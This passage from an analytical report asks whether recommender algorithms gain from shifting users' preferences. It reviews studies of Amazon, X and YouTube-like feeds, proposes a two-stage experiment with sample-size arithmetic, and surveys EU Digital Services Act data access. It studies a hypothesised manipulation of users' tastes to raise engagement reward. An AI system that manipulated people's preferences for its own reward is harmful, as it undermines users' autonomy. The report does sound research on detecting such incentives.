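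People can learn in a similar way from watching a film. Aridor and colleagues found that seeing one film made people more certain about similar films, and that people were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. A recommendation for one thriller could therefore lead someone to watch several without changing how much they like thrillers. The sleep-reminder experiment has a related problem, because the two groups' feeds had diverged and users in the two groups were no longer choosing from the same options.

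Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for a slower change in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He tested a theory close to Russell's, that companies profit from making users more predictable and therefore make it harder for them to change their preferences. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, comes from earlier work by Rakova and Chowdhury. For each reader and category, such as thrillers, it starts with a score for each period:

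score = sum over the books rated of (relevance to the category × stars given)

A reader counts as having changed her preferences when her score goes from unusually high to unusually low by her own recent standards. The barrier is the sum of her scores in between. For example, if a reader's thriller score is unusually high in one period, then 12, 10 and 11 in the next three, and then unusually low, her barrier is 12 + 10 + 11 = 33. If her score had dropped to the low level after a single period at 12, her barrier would have been 12.

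Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over twenty years, after allowing for how many books people rated. His sample included only about 51,000 of the roughly 15 million readers in the original dataset, because the rest had rated too few books or had never changed their preferences by this measure. This is a serious problem for his test of the theory, because a reader whom Amazon's recommendations had permanently locked into one category would never enter the sample.

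The measure could also rise for reasons unrelated to recommendations. If readers became more generous and gave every book 10% more stars, the scores, the thresholds and therefore the barrier would all rise by 10%, although changing would be no harder for anyone. The study has no comparison group of readers without recommendations, and few observations from the early years. Ratings are also a small part of what Amazon's recommender learns from, compared with browsing and purchases. Rystrøm says he found no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

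### Whether changed users yield more reward

Far fewer studies test Russell's premise that a recommender gains when its users' preferences shift. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and more conservative on some issues. But the extra engagement could be entirely due to the feed showing more popular posts. To test the premise, they would have had to compare people whose views had changed with similar people on the same feed whose views had not.

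The experiments on partisan hostility do not support the idea that angrier users are worth more to the platform. People who saw more hostile posts opened X an average of 1.53 times a day, compared with 1.65 for the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reducing such posts made no significant difference either. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

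On the YouTube-like site, slanted recommendations lengthened some sessions and shortened others. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if the menus were slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier. Both effects are large, since the average session lasted 18 minutes. Liu and colleagues suspect that their moderates leaned liberal and disliked a menu full of conservative videos. A recommender designed to keep them watching would have done better to follow their existing views than to push against them, at least within one session.

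## Why evidence about incentives is scarce and what would supply it

Finding out why a recommender made its choices, and not only how those choices affected people, would require retraining the model and obtaining records that companies rarely share.

### What outsiders cannot see

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to the common assumption that these algorithms are black boxes too complicated to understand. The Institute is right that a lot is known about how they work in general. The facts outsiders lack are mostly about a particular system at a particular time.

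Outside researchers usually don't know a recommender's training objective or the period over which it counts results. YouTube's engineers disclosed theirs in 2019, but the system may have changed since. X has published the weights in its ranking formula but not how it chose them.

Outsiders also lack exploration data, which a company gets by showing some items at random. A recommender normally shows people a video because it predicts they will like it, so those who saw the video differ from those who didn't. Rawat explains that using logs to estimate the effect of a different policy requires extra assumptions. One is, roughly, that the recorded history accounts for everything that influenced both what the system showed and what the person did next. A company is well placed to satisfy this assumption because its recommender can act only on its inputs, all of which the company can store, whereas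 an outsider who has only posts and clicks can't satisfy it. Even the company needs some random showings to learn about items its recommender would otherwise leave out.

Companies seldom describe the versions of their recommender systems that they reject, although those would reveal more about what a company selects for than the versions it launches. For example, if a company kept rejecting versions that users rated more highly but that led them to watch less, only the rejected versions would show it.

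Some companies also keep a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on an old version or an unpersonalised feed for months or years. Twitter had one. These groups are almost a ready-made test of whether a recommender changes people, but outsiders can't survey them or move them to another feed.

Access to simpler data has got worse. X withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

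### What company papers measure

Companies publish experiments on real users. Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week, and Spotify tested its podcast forecasts for two months. The main results are usually time in the app, items watched or saved, and how many people came back. They don't include what users would have chosen from the same options before and after the test. Pinterest's count of users with two or more kinds of interest comes closest, but it measures what people did on feeds that already differed.

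A company has little commercial reason to measure users' preferences separately from their behaviour, because it decides what to launch based on behaviour, whatever caused it. Zhu and colleagues add that intrusive evaluations on a live platform can hurt the company's business, which is why researchers build simulators.

### An experiment in two stages

A company could settle much of the question with a two-stage experiment. The first stage, which extends a design that zdgroff sketched on the Effective Altruism Forum, would test whether a recommender that optimizes over a longer horizon changes users more. The second would test whether the recommender makes its choices because of that change. This would answer the objection, raised on the forum, that such a design cannot show why the algorithm chooses what it does.

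The first stage has five steps:

1. Give every participant the same test menu, for instance pairs of videos with a fair description of each, and record what they pick. Ask them what they want to see more and less of.
2. Randomly assign them to two versions of one recommender that differ only in horizon. One version credits a video with the viewer's immediate reaction, and the other also credits it with what she does over the following month. Each version retrains only on its own group's log.
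3. Run both versions for several months, so that slow changes in taste have time to form.
4. Move both groups to the same neutral recommender, which ignores everything recorded during the experiment, including the accounts people have followed.
5. Repeat the test menu and the questions straight away and again some weeks later, then compare the groups.

The separate logs matter because, in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a click predictor trained partly on a planner's data behaved much like the planner. The neutral recommender matters because people whose feeds still differ aren't choosing from the same options. The descriptions on the test menu reduce but can't remove differences in what people know. Repeating the test some weeks later helps distinguish a lasting taste from a passing mood.

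The company also has to test people who stopped using the app, because their leaving can change the average even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose half of users pick an angry video from the menu 60% of the time and the other half 40%, for an average of 50%. If one version drives away 2% of the less interested half, the average among those who remain rises to 50.1%.

A difference between the groups would show that the longer horizon affected what people want. If there were no difference, both versions might still have changed people by the same amount. A third group shown randomly chosen videos would help detect that.

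None of this tests for an incentive, because the long-horizon version might have changed what people want as a side effect. In the second stage, engineers therefore apply the counterfactual test described earlier by retraining that version with no reward for changing preferences. Each recommendation still gets credit for later clicks, but only those the viewer would have made if her preferences had stayed as they were when she saw it.

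The earlier example of items A and B, in which repeated showings give the viewer a taste for B, illustrates what to look for. The table lists how many expected clicks the learner would credit to each item over ten showings.

| First click probability of B | A | B with full credit | B without credit for the shift | Choice without that credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | A |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | B |

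With full credit, the learner shows B in both cases. Removing the credit makes it switch to A only if B starts at 0.4, so the gain from changing the viewer determined its choice only in that case.

Engineers can compare the retrained policy with the original without deploying it to users. They can give both policies the same stored viewing histories and count how often they recommend different videos. The difference would be evidence only if it exceeded the chance differences between training runs with the same reward.

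The hard part is working out which later clicks to remove. The first stage measures only the total effect of a whole feed, so the company would also have to show particular videos to a few people at random and give them the test menu later. If it mistook new information for a new taste, it would remove too much credit. The policy might then change even if the recommender had only been showing people channels that suited their existing tastes.

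The two stages can produce different results. If the groups' tastes differ but the policy stays the same after retraining, the recommender is changing people, but not to increase its reward. If the policy changes but the groups' tastes don't differ, the recommender may be optimizing for an influence that exists only in its model of users. An unchanged policy doesn't rule out an incentive that a stronger learner would act on, or one that comes from A/B tests rather than training.

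### How many users it takes

Suppose the longer horizon moves the share of people who pick the angry video from 50% to 50.1%, and each person makes one choice. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the choice rate, 0.5, and δ is the difference to detect, 0.001. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.000001, or about 3.9 million people per group.

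Two such groups would total 8 million people, or 2% of a service with 400 million daily users, and few organisations other than platforms could recruit them. The seven-week experiment on X's feeds had 4,965 participants. If each participant made one choice, an experiment that size could reliably detect only differences of about 4 percentage points or more.

Asking each person for more choices reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns, because one person's choices are correlated. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, 20 choices per person reduce the requirement to about 570,000 people per group, and no number of choices brings it below about 390,000. Adjusting for each person's answers on the first menu might halve these figures. Larger effects require far fewer people. Detecting a shift of one percentage point takes about 39,000 people per group, even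 with only one choice each.

### What outsiders can do instead

Researchers have four partial substitutes, none of which covers both stages on a real system.

| Method | Real people | Random assignment | Tests an effect on preferences | Tests an incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | No | Yes, of viewing histories | No | No |
| Data donation | Yes | No | Weakly | No |
| Browser tool that reranks a feed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the order it imposes | No |
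| Simulator fitted to logs | No | Yes | Only for simulated users | Yes, for the simulated system |

**Sock-puppet audits** use automated accounts that watch or click by a fixed rule. The researcher controls each account's history, so she can see how the recommender responds to it. She could look for a suspicious sequence, such as weeks of unpopular videos followed by weeks of popular ones on the same theme. But the accounts have no tastes to change, and she doesn't know whether a real viewer would have been more likely to click on the videos the recommender didn't show than on the ones it did.

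In data donation, people download the record a platform holds about them and give it to researchers. The record can cover years of real use, including private viewing that no public dataset contains. However, the donors are volunteers, and their tastes influenced what they saw. If a donor's record shows more and more political videos, the feed may have responded to a growing interest in politics or helped create it. The record also lacks the other videos the recommender considered and the probability with which it chose each video it showed.

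Browser tools come closest to the first stage. Researchers can randomise users without the platform's permission and could show everyone the same test menu at the end. But the tools can only rearrange or hide what the platform sends, they don't easily reach people who use phone apps, and the platform's recommender keeps learning from the altered feed. The experiment also compares two orderings that researchers designed, so it can't show what training with a longer horizon would do.

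A simulator is the only substitute in which outsiders can carry out the second stage, because they own the learner and can change its reward. They can also measure preferences before any exposure, as Zhu and colleagues did. How well the result applies to a deployed system depends on how closely the simulated users' responses to influence match those of real users. A simulator fitted to logs can fail to separate the effects of influence from existing tastes.

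### Access under Article 40

The European Union has tried to give researchers better data through Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the platform itself for public data, such as posts and likes. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator for data that are not public.

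The second route could help researchers study the effects of recommenders. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* ("Europe forces data open, but their use remains locked") reports that Victor Alamercery, a European Commission official, told a meeting in Paris that this route covers what content individual people were exposed to and the results of tests on algorithms, and that researchers had never had access to such data before. Researchers had asked for the platforms' A/B test data while the rules were being drawn up, according to Bruns's account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

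The process opened in October 2025 and has so far supplied nothing. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mainly about matters such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained access at that point. Bruns wrote on 16 September that regulators had still not approved any applications.

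At least one application has failed. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026, finding fault on five of seven counts, including data security and the justification for the data and periods requested. Both work full time at universities, but they also failed to prove that they were eligible researchers because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff, and they blame themselves for applying too soon.

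After approval, the Irish regulator, which is responsible for most of the large platforms, sends the platform a "reasoned request". The Law Reform Commission's revised text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* requires the platform to comply, but a legal guide on Mondaq lists an appeal, requests for amendments and mediation among the stages that may come before it does.

Researchers have gained more through the route for public data, though it took legal action. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. It had found that X accepted only 4.7% of their requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, access to public data ahead of the Hungarian elections. In July the Commission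 accepted X's promise of free access and faster decisions, though Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that anyone can judge it until researchers apply. The Commission also holds that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically without asking the platform, as the German site netzpolitik.org explains in *Digital Services Act*. But public data only show what people posted and liked, not what the recommender showed each of them, so researchers can't use them for either stage of the experiment.

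Researchers can use Article 40(4) only to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors, so a project on polarisation would qualify more easily than one on a growing taste for long videos. They must also specify the data they want without having seen it. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns describes these as underdeveloped and highly superficial. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms tend to interpret "data" as aggregated, predefined datasets. Tracing a change in taste instead requires each person's sequence of recommendations and choices.

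Even a generous response wouldn't complete the second stage, because a log of past tests can't show what the recommender would have done with a different reward. The company would have to retrain the recommender or let someone else do so. The yearly risk reports that the Act requires don't supply this evidence either. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that these reports don't establish whether companies keep users safe.

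### Companies' reasons for withholding data

Platforms opposed the Article 40 rules, arguing that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them negligently. The worry has some basis, since Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. But Bruns notes that the same platforms regularly sell such data to paying customers, and the applicants have to meet strict security standards. The first stage also requires the company to share very little personal data. For the main comparison, it would only need to publish how often each group picked each option on the test menu and how many people dropped out.

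Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold the training objective and the model, and the Digital Services Act lets a platform ask for a data request to be amended to protect such secrets. An auditor inside the company could run the second stage and publish only how often the two policies disagreed, which would reveal little to a competitor. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, much as they have to trust the platforms that supply Article 40 data. Alamercery suggests checking that data against other sources, such as court documents and advertising registers.

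A company might also object to keeping people on a version it suspects of manipulating them. If that version is already its normal recommender, however, the experiment doesn't expose anyone new to it, and moves half of the participants to a version with a shorter horizon. The downside is then mostly commercial, because the shorter-horizon version may get less viewing for several months.

Google and Facebook had both used reinforcement learning in their recommenders but didn't respond to questions in 2022, according to *Research Shows Recommender Systems Can Use AI To Manipulate Our Preferences*, a summary by Slashdot reader silverjacket of an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Silverjacket doesn't say what the questions were. A company with nothing to hide might also ignore a journalist, so the lack of response isn't evidence of an incentive to change what users want.
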